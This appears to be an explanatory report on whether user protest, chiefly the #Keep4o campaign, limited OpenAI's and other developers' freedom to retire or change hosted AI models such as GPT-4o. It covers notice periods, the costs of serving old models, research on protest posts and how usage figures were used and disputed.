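# Whether User Backlash Limits Developers' Freedom to Retire or Change AI Models

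## What developers decide when they retire or change a model

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the AI models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and restored it within days after users protested. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again and did not restore it, despite further protests.

OpenAI could do both because GPT-4o is a hosted model. A language model is essentially its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer uses to turn a user's message into a reply. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights to itself and runs the model on computers it controls, so users lose access when OpenAI stops running it. Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download (known as open weights), and in practice they cannot get the copies back.

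### Apps, interfaces and the names of models

Most people use hosted models through a chat app. The developer chooses which models the app offers and which one is the default, meaning the one that answers unless the user picks another. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 641 days after releasing it, and that the model was the default for 451 of those days.

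Software companies mostly use an application programming interface (API) instead. Their programs send requests directly to the developer's computers and name the model they want, and the customers of a translation service, for example, may not know which model it uses. When Anthropic retires one of its Claude models from its API, requests for that model fail with an error, so the programmer finds out at once. In ChatGPT, by contrast, the old conversation stays on the screen and a different model writes the next reply. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations begun with GPT-4o continue with successors from the GPT-5 series.

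A developer can also retire a model in one place and keep it in another, so a retirement date may apply only to a particular product or platform. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged, and business and university customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that users build within ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026. Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models may set their own retirement dates.

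Developers also decide which version of a model an undated name refers to. A snapshot is a dated version, such as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024, that does not change after release. One undated name, chatgpt-4o-latest, gave API customers the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to release that version's improvements as a dated snapshot, but as Wu points out, it had not done so by August 2026. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February 2026, four days after retiring GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After that, anyone who turned to the API for the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT found only snapshots from 2024.

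Since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, software called a router has selected the model for each message. OpenAI says the choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needs and any explicit request, such as an instruction to think hard. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was a collection of models, some weaker and cheaper than others. A developer with a router can change what users experience without altering or retiring any model. It can also use the router as a safeguard. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

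### Five separate freedoms

"Control over a model" covers at least five things that a developer may be free to do:

- stop serving the model, in the app, in the API or in both;
- choose when that happens, and how much warning users get;
- change how the model behaves while it stays in service, by further training, by rewriting the standing instructions it receives, or by adjusting the router;
- delete the weights, after which nobody can bring the model back;
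- keep the weights private.

A developer can lose one of these freedoms and keep the rest. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, which gives up the freedom to delete them. Anthropic then retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Claude Opus 4 in June and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November. The commitment did not require it to keep serving these models or to give their weights to anyone else.

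The five decisions also differ in whether a developer can reverse them. A developer that postpones a retirement under protest can set a new date a few months later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. One that changes a model's behaviour can usually restore the earlier version. Deleting or publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so publishing them in response to a protest would bind the developer permanently, unlike keeping the model in the app for another six months.

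### Why developers retire models at all

Keeping an old model available costs money even when few people use it. Its weights must be loaded into the memory of expensive specialised chips before it can answer anything, and the developer must keep enough of those chips ready for busy hours. Anthropic writes in its *Commitments* that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves.

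If that is right, unpopular models cost more per user to keep available. Suppose two models have the same fixed cost of availability, and half of all users choose one while 0.1% choose the other. The fixed cost per user is then 500 times higher for the unpopular model. The equal fixed costs are an assumption, but OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026. Anthropic's rule can hardly account for all costs, since a heavily used model needs more chips than a little-used one. Anthropic also published no numbers with the rule, and used it to justify a practice whose drawbacks it acknowledged in the same document. Still, it is hard to dispute that the cost per user is higher for a model with fewer users.

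Chips are only part of the expense of keeping an old model available. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* also lists user support, evaluation, safety monitoring and a cluttered menu. OpenAI's own explanations lean towards these other burdens. It said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use, and its running list of API withdrawals, *Deprecations*, gives reasons that include declining usage, reliability and making it easier for customers to choose. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is more direct about hardware and gives the reason for retirement as ensuring capacity for new releases.

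Developers can still keep old models available. OpenAI tells API customers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Protesters who ask a developer to keep serving a model are mostly asking it to keep paying to do so.

### How much warning users get

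Developers have limited their own freedom over timing by publishing notice periods. A notice period runs from deprecation, when the developer announces that a model still in use will be retired, until its retirement. For its API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image models, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model. It also publishes tentative earliest retirement dates, usually a year after release, so Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, should not be retired before 22 September 2027.

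The dates in the two companies' notices show how the promises work out:

| Model | Place | Notice | Withdrawal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | OpenAI's API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, snapshots of August and November 2024 | OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
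| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's API | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

ChatGPT's users, the people most likely to have grown fond of a model, had 15 days' notice, far less than any API customer in the table. Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk to the minimum. All six Claude models for which it gave notice in 2026 got 60 to 62 days, compared with about six months for Opus 3. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, which appears to fall short of the six months it promises for generally available models. It gives no reason for the difference in its list of shutdowns. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum in October 2026 that the shutdown came "without required notice".

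### What counts as a constraint

These promises set a baseline. If a developer promised to serve a model for another six months and does so, protest has not delayed the model's retirement. A backlash (public protest, cancelled subscriptions, an organised campaign) constrains a developer when it changes a decision, delays it or makes it cost more.

It is hard to tell whether backlash changed a decision, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if GPT-4o's users had not objected. The comparison has to rest on the order of events, the company's stated reasons, and similar decisions that met no protest. Outsiders can observe a few kinds of change. The clearest is a reversal, where the developer undoes the decision, as OpenAI did in August 2025. In a delay, the developer keeps the decision but moves its date. The two can be hard to tell apart until some time has passed. GPT-4o's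 restoration looked like a reversal that summer, but it now looks more like a delay, because the model left ChatGPT for good 190 days after its first removal.

A developer may also make a concession, going ahead with its plan but giving the protesters something else. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it pointed to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Of these outcomes, concessions are the easiest for a company to exaggerate, because it has an incentive to present an improvement it wanted anyway as a response to its customers. Finally, a protest may have no effect. In autumn 2026, OpenAI received a request on its forum to keep two older text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter", but in mid-November the models were still scheduled to shut down in January.

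User protest can also influence developers without any public sign. A company that remembers an earlier backlash may keep a popular model for another year, or drop a planned change to its manner, before users hear of the plan. Public cases include only the changes that developers thought worth the trouble, so counting how often protests succeeded could badly understate their influence. The count could also overstate it if companies keep old models for their own reasons and outsiders credit the protests. Developers occasionally show signs of anticipating users' reactions. Anthropic, for instance, lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retirement, which shows that it considers those users' wishes in advance, though outsiders can't see how much weight it gives them.

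### Withdrawal as a safety control

The freedom to withdraw or change a model matters for safety as well as cost, because testing before release does not find every fault. Users and attackers find others later, including some that cause harmful behaviour across many conversations. The developer of a hosted model can then act on every copy at once by retraining it, routing certain subjects elsewhere or switching it off, whereas a faulty model with published weights keeps running wherever someone has downloaded it. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a United States export-control order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everybody, then restored access on 1 July. Anthropic disputed the government's grounds, so the episode is better evidence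 that a developer can suspend a hosted model within hours than that this suspension was necessary. Some notice policies allow for urgent withdrawals. OpenAI shortens its notice period when safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud service, reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency over security or compliance problems. Anthropic publishes its 60-day minimum without a similar exception, though a suspension like the one in June is not a retirement.

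## Who protests and what they ask for

Most research on people who object to losing a model concerns one campaign, #Keep4o, named after a hashtag that GPT-4o users adopted on X. Two researchers have analysed posts with the hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the nine days in August 2025 when OpenAI removed the model and agreed to bring it back. Wu's analysis covers eight months, ending a few weeks after OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

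### Nine days in August 2025

Lai, of Syracuse University, collected the public English-language posts, including replies, that carried the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. The ten busiest accounts produced 28.1% of the posts and one account posted 79 times, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. She did not filter out automated accounts.

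Two coders read every post and marked it for ten kinds of reliance or attachment. About 13% of posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the user relied on GPT-4o as a tool. About 27% showed emotional attachment, and around 6% showed both.

Only 55 posts (3.7%) received the code for productivity, so the 13% is not the share of people who needed GPT-4o for work. Most of the rest of the 13% seems to come from a code for users who felt that the model understood or validated them, which sounds closer to attachment than to work. The 27% may also be low. In a third of the posts (489), users treated the model as more than a tool and expected understanding from it, but Lai can't have counted that code towards the attachment figure, which covers only 402 posts. So work was a minor theme in the posts, and attachment was a larger one than the headline numbers suggest.

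Lai mainly argues that reliance and attachment explain why people were upset, and that the loss of choice explains why they turned their distress into a collective demand for rights. To test this, she used one list of words and phrases to grade how strongly a post described a loss of choice, from "suddenly changed" through "no option" to "forced". She used another to identify the language of rights, such as "democracy" and "consent", and a third to identify the language of grief and betrayal.

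Posts that mentioned lost choice used rights language more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%). The risk ratio was 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Grief language was not clearly more common in posts with explicit or coercive wording than in other posts. The risk ratio was 1.12, and the interval (0.64 to 1.96) easily includes no difference.

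Only 31 posts had coercive wording, and 16 of them (51.6%) used rights language. Of the 41 posts that described lost choice explicitly but without words like "forced", 14.6% used rights language, no more than the rest. Almost the whole association therefore appears to depend on those 16 posts, and Lai calls the jump only suggestive.

Lai's lists may also overlap. She gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language. She reports keeping the lists separate, but a post containing "removed without consent" would seem to match both, and even a few such posts would matter when the total is 16.

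The lists also caught only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a complaint about lost choice. Lai's published error rates imply that the readers found that complaint in roughly 45% of all posts, far more than showed attachment. This is better evidence that users minded losing the choice than that losing it drove them to protest. Everyone in the sample was already protesting, so the data can't show what separates a person who joins from one who doesn't. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) nonetheless cites Lai's risk ratio as proof that users who lose their agency are twice as likely to join the resistance.

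### Eight months, 38 languages

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out replies, reposts and quotations. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to analyse, about 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and 48% made an explicit claim, meaning the user asked for something or asserted a principle about how OpenAI should behave.

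A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Reason | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |
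| Other | 1.6% |

No reason dominates, and even the most common, trust and relationship, appears in only about 15% of all the posts Wu analysed. Lai's figure for attachment is 27%, but it covers any expression of attachment, whereas Wu counted a relationship only when the user offered it as a reason.

The claims were more concentrated:

| Claim | Share of the 27,560 posts that made one |
|---|---|
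| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| Let users control which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Manage replacement fairly | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model long term or allow independent use | 3.5% |
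| Other | 1.4% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

Despite the campaign's name, Keep4o supporters asked for accountability more often than for the model. Part of the explanation may be that Wu's coding rules did not count hashtags as claims. Every post in the collection carried #keep4o, which is itself a request to keep the model. A user who complained only about OpenAI's silence was therefore counted as wanting accountability but not access.

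Even so, 56% of the posts that asked for access to GPT-4o also asked for something else. This affects how far protest can limit a developer, because OpenAI could explain its decisions better and give more notice without keeping GPT-4o available any longer.

The organisers asked for more than most posters did. Their February 2026 press release demanded restored access, a signed public apology and the release of GPT-4o's text-only weights. Requests for the weights belong to a category that made up only 3.5% of posts with a claim.

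Wu, an independent researcher, had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, categorize the posts according to written rules. The reliability checks are unfinished. So far, five AI models and one human have recoded the reasons in 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good enough for the broad pattern. Nobody has yet tested the claims this way, so the four-point gap between accountability and access shouldn't carry much weight.

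### Protesters outside English-language X

Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, followed discussions on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Many critics complained that GPT-5 performed worse, or that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. Lin argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and users who liked GPT-5 dismissed these complaints by attributing the whole reaction to emotional attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English posts, also includes complaints about uneven performance alongside expressions of grief. When GPT-4o finally left ChatGPT, Wired described mourning around the world and especially in China, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* (2026).

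Some of the protesters are disabled or neurodivergent people who say GPT-4o helped them to work, write or deal with others. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, surveyed GPT-4o users about this and addressed their findings to OpenAI and to the justice departments of California and Delaware. Both disclose that they belong to the campaign and rely on the model. The organisers say that 604 people took part and that 47% of those who used GPT-4o for accessibility reported a therapist who viewed it positively, while none reported one who viewed it negatively. A result that lopsided reflects who answered more than what therapists think. The survey still suggests that some protesters used the model as an accessibility aid, which neither "work tool" nor "companion" quite describes.

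### Why they protest instead of leaving

Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between customers leaving when a product gets worse (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Loyalty affects which they choose. If a bakery's bread gets worse, most people switch to another bakery without complaining.

GPT-4o's users could switch to many other chatbots, but no other company offered GPT-4o. As with other services, switching was also inconvenient, because they had spent months learning what to ask for and how, and had built up a history of conversations. Wu cites research on online platforms which found that users who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when the service changes.

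The difficulty was greater for users attached to a companion. Lai draws on Jaime Banks's study of Soulmate, an AI companion app that shut down. Some Soulmate users thought they could move their companion and tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved as if it had died. Users in the #Keep4o posts mostly tied the companion to GPT-4o itself, so in their view it would not be the same companion on another model, such as Google's Gemini. One wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

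OpenAI might not be able to rebuild Rui either. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026), one of the company's developers explained that a model's personality varies with random factors in every training run. Users who want that character need the existing weights, which OpenAI holds, so their only option is to complain to the company.

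Wu's numbers fit this account. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of the posts that gave a reason said that no alternative was equivalent. But people who switched to another chatbot in August had little reason to post under #keep4o in October, so the hashtag selects for people who chose voice and would make exit look rare even if it were common. Exit was also not completely closed, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to make their own substitutes before the February retirement.

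Reactance, a theory from psychology, helps explain why these users were angry at the company and not only sad. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom they had will try to get it back by resisting, finding a way round the restriction or recruiting others. Lai cites later experiments suggesting that people resist a limit more strongly when it is an open, coercive threat than when it comes about passively. The launch of GPT-5 was very likely to provoke reactance, because OpenAI took the old models away without warning and many of the people affected were paying partly for the choice. Reactance would also explain why complaints about choice were so common in Lai's sample, since a user doesn't have to love GPT-4o to resent losing the option.

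Reactance theory explains the February 2026 backlash less well. This time OpenAI gave 15 days' notice and offered controls for a warmer tone, which ought to have softened the reaction. Yet Wu found more posts around that retirement than at any other point in the eight months. Several things could explain this: the organisers thought Altman had promised much longer notice, the removal now looked final, and the campaign had had half a year to organise. A count of posts can't distinguish between these explanations.

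### How many protesters, and how many users

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not make clear whether this was a share of monthly or daily users. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, put ChatGPT's monthly users at about 810 million in late 2025, so 0.1% would be about 810,000 people. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that 250.5 million people use the mobile app each day, so 0.1% would be about 250,000. The protest organisers speak of hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers, so the two sides roughly agree on the number of users.

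Wu's 6,270 accounts equal about one for every 40 to 130 of those daily users. The comparison is rough because the accounts cover eight months, one person can run several, and some protesters never used X. But it suggests that most people still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 never posted under the hashtag. The gap was far wider in August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for nearly everyone who used ChatGPT, and Lai found 381 accounts posting in English.

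The campaign calls the 0.1% figure a "manufactured statistic" because it counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after August 2025. The objection has some merit. If, for illustration, one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of subscribers. OpenAI gave no figure for subscribers alone in its announcement. The organisers also say that OpenAI drove people away by passing their conversations to other models, which would make the company partly responsible for the low usage.

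In an August 2025 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Altman promised to let subscribers keep GPT-4o and said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models. By that test, an account that posted 79 times counted as one user, the same as a subscriber who opened GPT-4o every day and never complained.

### Did they cancel?

The #keep4o movement threatened to hold a "Global Cancellation Strike" on 13 February 2026 unless OpenAI met its demands by the night before. TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* (2026) also reported talk of cancelling among what it called a passionate but small group of users. OpenAI would have seen any cancellations in its subscriptions, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a count of those made over GPT-4o, or a survey asking former subscribers whether they left because of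 it.

The closest available evidence on cancellations is YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which tracks American consumers through their emailed receipts. Of 40,857 people paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still active six months later. Among 2,439 people paying for both, 72.5% were. The period includes GPT-4o's retirement, but YipitData doesn't separate subscribers by the model they used or their reason for leaving, and it warns that it misses some cancellations. Without a comparable six-month period in which OpenAI retired no models, it is impossible to tell whether losing about a fifth of subscribers is unusual.

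Another dispute in the same month had a much clearer effect on uninstalls. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the department. Over the next few days, uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. Those 30 days include both the announcement of GPT-4o's retirement and the retirement itself, so any uninstalls over GPT-4o are already counted in that lower baseline.

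Some users may still have left over GPT-4o. A monthly average can hide one day's losses, and Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription* points out that uninstalling the app does not cancel a subscription. Someone who stopped paying might well keep the free app. The group was also so small that the overall figures would hardly have changed even if everyone in it had left. Grant, in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, found that the number of daily ChatGPT users stopped growing in September 2025 and that users spent less time in the app, but he doesn't link this to GPT-4o, which had been back for a month by then.

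### From posts to decisions

Posts are reasonably good evidence of what protesters say they want. Lai, Wu and Lin used different samples and methods, and all three found attachment, complaints about quality and anger over lost choice. But posts can't establish how common each motive is among GPT-4o's users, most of whom said nothing, or show that the stated reasons are the real ones. Lai notes that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage, and Wu treats the reasons as users' public grounds for their position, which may not be their underlying motives. Someone embarrassed about loving a chatbot, for example, may prefer to write about consumer rights.

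Posts are much weaker evidence of influence. Altman made his promise to subscribers on 8 August 2025, and six of the nine days Lai sampled came after that, so a large part of her sample can't have contributed to the decision. OpenAI later attributed the model's return to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying customers, who wanted warmth and more time to move creative work to another model. The posts express similar wishes, but the researchers can't tell which accounts belonged to subscribers. OpenAI could see its subscribers' usage, cancellations and complaints to customer support, but it has published almost none of this. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 even though posting was at its height, which suggests that the number of posts didn't decide the matter.

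## Retiring a model against protest

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Its notice listed eight older models that would be removed at the same time, including GPT-4.5, which was costly to run, and o3, which reasons at length before answering. Willison (2025) copied the notice in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* and remarked that it allowed no deprecation period. Users lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and their GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. The 7 August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* now describes GPT-5 without naming the models it replaced, but Willison's copy preserves the list.

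Enterprise customers had a little longer, with a week left to use the old models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*.

OpenAI had given more warning four months earlier, when it announced on 10 April that GPT-4 would leave ChatGPT on 30 April. But in August it also wanted to remove the long menu of models. In VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson said GPT-5 would replace all the others "so users don't have to pick depending on each task". Keeping the old models for another month would have worked against that plan.

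OpenAI abandoned the plan after about a day. On Friday 8 August, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said that OpenAI would bring the model back for subscribers to Plus, its cheaper main plan, and would watch usage to decide how long to support it. (Willison copied the post that Friday, minutes after it appeared, though some accounts date the promise to Sunday 10 August.) On 12 August GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users by default. Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever did deprecate the model.

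VentureBeat reported that the default covered every paid plan, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200. Subscribers also regained o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 through a setting. Free users got none of these models back, then or later, although GPT-4o had been their default until its removal in August, the week before.

OpenAI also did not promise subscribers that they could keep the model. In *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that failing to keep GPT-4o "at least in the interim" had been a miss. Altman's promise to watch usage was just as provisional. Both men regretted how OpenAI had withdrawn the model, but neither ruled out withdrawing it again.

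### What changed OpenAI's mind

Users were angry about several things that week. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5's router, which it called a broken "autoswitcher", was sending questions to the wrong models, and that GPT-5 performed inconsistently compared with GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost a working routine, users who suspected OpenAI of steering them to cheaper models, and users who were grieving. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and credited GPT-4o with helping them through depression.

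OpenAI answered these complaints separately. It set the limit for GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode at 3,000 messages a week, let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and promised to show which model was replying. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer by default. If faults in GPT-5 had been the only problem, OpenAI could have fixed them and left GPT-4o out of ChatGPT.

Protest almost certainly caused the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI had said on 7 August that GPT-5 would replace all its older models, and a day later Altman addressed the protesters directly and gave them the model back. Little else could have changed the company's mind so quickly. It is less clear whether protest over the removal would have been enough if the launch had gone smoothly. The router was failing when Altman made the decision, so the old models also served as a stopgap for subscribers whose work GPT-5 had disrupted.

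It is unclear from OpenAI's explanations which complaint mattered most. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, but the mistake he admitted was suddenly withdrawing models that users "depended on in their workflows". Turley talked about attachment. In January 2026 OpenAI cited both creative work and the model's warmth. Restoring GPT-4o served both the users who were attached to it and those who relied on it for work, so the company didn't need to choose between these explanations. It also restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, for which nobody ran a campaign like #Keep4o, so the sudden loss of choice probably influenced the decision separately from affection for GPT-4o.

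OpenAI scaled back the router over the following year. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching free users to its reasoning model, saying this was "to maximize choice". In September 2026 it ended the same switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes. Users who had objected to automatic switching in August 2025 eventually got most of what they wanted, but protest may have had little to do with that. Reasoning takes more computing than a quick reply, so OpenAI may have saved money by making free users ask for it.

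### Why the reversal was cheap

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it had never stopped running the model. The August removal applied only to ChatGPT, and, as Willison noted at the time, API customers could still use GPT-4o. OpenAI only had to put the model back in the ChatGPT menu and assign enough chips to serve the people who chose it.

Even the extra chips may not have cost much. Messages to GPT-4o mostly replace messages to GPT-5, so the total barely changes. The added expense comes mainly from splitting the same traffic between more models, each of which needs spare capacity for busy hours.

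OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 on the same day, and users were just as unprepared, but it brought the model back only for Pro subscribers at $200 a month. Altman explained that GPT-4.5 "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run these models. OpenAI offered GPT-4o, which was cheaper to run, on every paid plan. Fewer people may have asked for GPT-4.5, which would also help to explain the narrower offer.

### The second retirement

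On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It expected objections, writing that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users", but had decided to go ahead.

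OpenAI kept to its retirement date for GPT-4o even though posting under #keep4o peaked, organisers called for mass cancellations, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* drew attention to worries about accessibility.

Four days later OpenAI also shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name through which programmers could use ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. It had said in January that there were no changes in the API "at this time", which was true of the dated snapshots. Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o* explained that the "latest" name had a separate timetable. A ChatGPT user who had planned to keep using the model through the API could therefore have thought that OpenAI's statement covered this version too.

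By then almost every condition that had favoured the protesters in August had changed. GPT-4o was no longer the default for hundreds of millions of people, its removal was not a surprise, and GPT-5.2 had been available for two months without a comparable failure. OpenAI had also added tone settings and made its newer models more conversational over the winter.

The cost of running GPT-4o doesn't explain the different outcome very well. When OpenAI refused to give subscribers the model, it was still running the November 2024 snapshot in its API, where it kept it for the rest of the year, and could in principle have offered them that version. Subscribers might not have been satisfied, since it was not quite the model they knew, and OpenAI would have had to keep supporting it in the app.

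Businesses got more time than the protesters. They could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, while individual subscribers had 15 days. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also describes a setting that lets organisations keep selected older models for a limited transition period. Companies have contracts, staff to retrain and larger bills, and OpenAI seems to have allowed for this without their having to campaign publicly.

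### Whether two weeks was "plenty of notice"

Altman never said how much notice "plenty" meant. On the most lenient reading, he was promising not to repeat the overnight removal of August 2025, and OpenAI kept that promise by giving 15 days' warning. Subscribers had also known since August that OpenAI would watch usage to decide the model's future.

OpenAI's treatment of other models makes that reading hard to accept. It retired GPT-5's Instant and Thinking versions from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but it had given their users 93 days' notice, on 12 November 2025. GPT-4o's users, the only ones with a personal pledge from the chief executive, got 15 days, fewer than the 20 that GPT-4's users got in April 2025. Platformer had argued after the August backlash that people deserve at least several months' notice.

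OpenAI has a better defence if judged on the total time users had access. By June 2026 it had a general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor's release. Under that rule GPT-4o, which GPT-5 replaced on 7 August 2025, would have left on 5 November. Subscribers had access for most of the 190 days between GPT-5's release and GPT-4o's final retirement.

But users did not know they had 190 days. Someone moving a half-finished novel, or an assistant they rely on because of a disability, needs to know the final date to plan. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, and two weeks fell well short of any ordinary meaning of that word. OpenAI appears to have faced few consequences for this. The pledge was a social media post, and users had no obvious way to enforce it.

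### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's 0.1% figure and the campaign's own estimate both imply hundreds of thousands of users. The disagreement is over whether so small a percentage shows that few people wanted GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's usage depended partly on whether it was the default. Before August 2025 it was, and Willison observed that many people had stayed with it without trying newer models, so its popularity overstated how many preferred it. Usage became an underestimate after GPT-5 and its successors took over as the default, because people then had to choose GPT-4o deliberately each time.

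The paywall matters more because, as the campaign points out, OpenAI's total included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. The share of subscribers choosing it was therefore higher, about 2% if one user in twenty paid.

Counting by the day lowers the figure further. Someone who opened GPT-4o every Sunday to write fiction would count on one day in seven.

Still, the corrected figure is small. Paying users had GPT-4o in their menu by default and could select it in a couple of clicks, but the great majority chose something else on any given day. The 0.1% figure understates demand, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but the objection doesn't show that most subscribers wanted the old model.

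The larger difficulty is that OpenAI could influence the measure it used to decide. It chose the default model, decided who could select the older one, and never said how much usage would save it. OpenAI used similar reasoning in May 2026, when it retired o3 and GPT-4.5 for "limited usage" while only paying users could reach them, through a settings page. Low usage can be a good reason to retire a model, but a company gives up little control by promising to watch usage.

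### The retirements that drew less attention

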